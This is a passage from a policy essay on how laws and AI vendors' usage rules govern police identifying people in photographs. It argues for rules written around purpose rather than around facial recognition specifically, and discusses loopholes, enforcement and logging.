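| Oakland's purchasing ordinance | Possibly | It covers new purposes, if the assistant counts as a surveillance tool |
| EU data protection law | Yes | A name is personal data, however the police got it |
| OpenAI's approval rule | Yes | It names law enforcement purposes |
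| Anthropic's rule | Yes | It forbids naming people in images by any method |

A supplier's rule can fail in the same way as a law. According to Biometric Update, Microsoft's 2024 terms bar American police from using its cloud version of OpenAI's models for facial recognition. The terms apply to one kind of buyer and one technique, so they would stop the first detective but probably not the second.

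In practice the two cases overlap. Sony and colleagues found that some general models matched faces better when the picture also showed hair, ears and shoulders, with a wider crop raising one model's detection rate from 65% to 82%. If an assistant names someone from a full photograph, an inspector may be unable to tell whether it relied on the face or the shirt, and the assistant's own explanation wouldn't resolve this.

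That uncertainty helps anyone who wants to argue that a rule doesn't apply to them. In 2026 Meta began estimating users' ages by analysing pictures for clues such as height and bone structure. Biometric Update quoted the company as saying, "We want to be clear: this is not facial recognition." Meta has a point, since estimating an age doesn't identify anyone. But a law about facial recognition would lead to the same argument over every new method that does identify people.

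### Writing the rule around the purpose

A city could instead forbid police to use software to identify an unknown person in a picture, whether from the face or anything else, except when investigating listed serious crimes. This rule would cover both detectives, and it would still apply if the police changed supplier or a new method emerged.

Critics could object that the rule is too broad, since detectives have always read name badges and looked up number plates, and few people want them to stop. The rule could exempt searches for a name or number that the officer read personally, and apply only when software proposes the identity. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as a program that makes a blurred number plate readable.

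Rules specific to facial recognition are still worth having where the technique creates its own danger. A camera system can check every passing face against a watchlist of 10,000 people, which no one can do by recognising clothing such as football shirts. Requiring consent for face templates also makes sense, because people can't change their faces as they can their clothes.

A rule about purpose is harder to enforce from a log alone. The question "Who is this?" reveals its purpose, but a question about a club badge looks innocent unless the inspector can also see the case file. With an open-weight model there may be no log outside the police force, and several of the models that can match faces are small enough to run on an ordinary office computer with a good graphics card. The force would therefore have to record in the case file each time software suggested a name, and which software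 it was. The New Jersey Supreme Court's 2026 ruling already goes some way towards this by requiring prosecutors to identify the tools that investigators used. If that duty applied to both detectives, a defence lawyer could ask who else might have been wearing the shirt.
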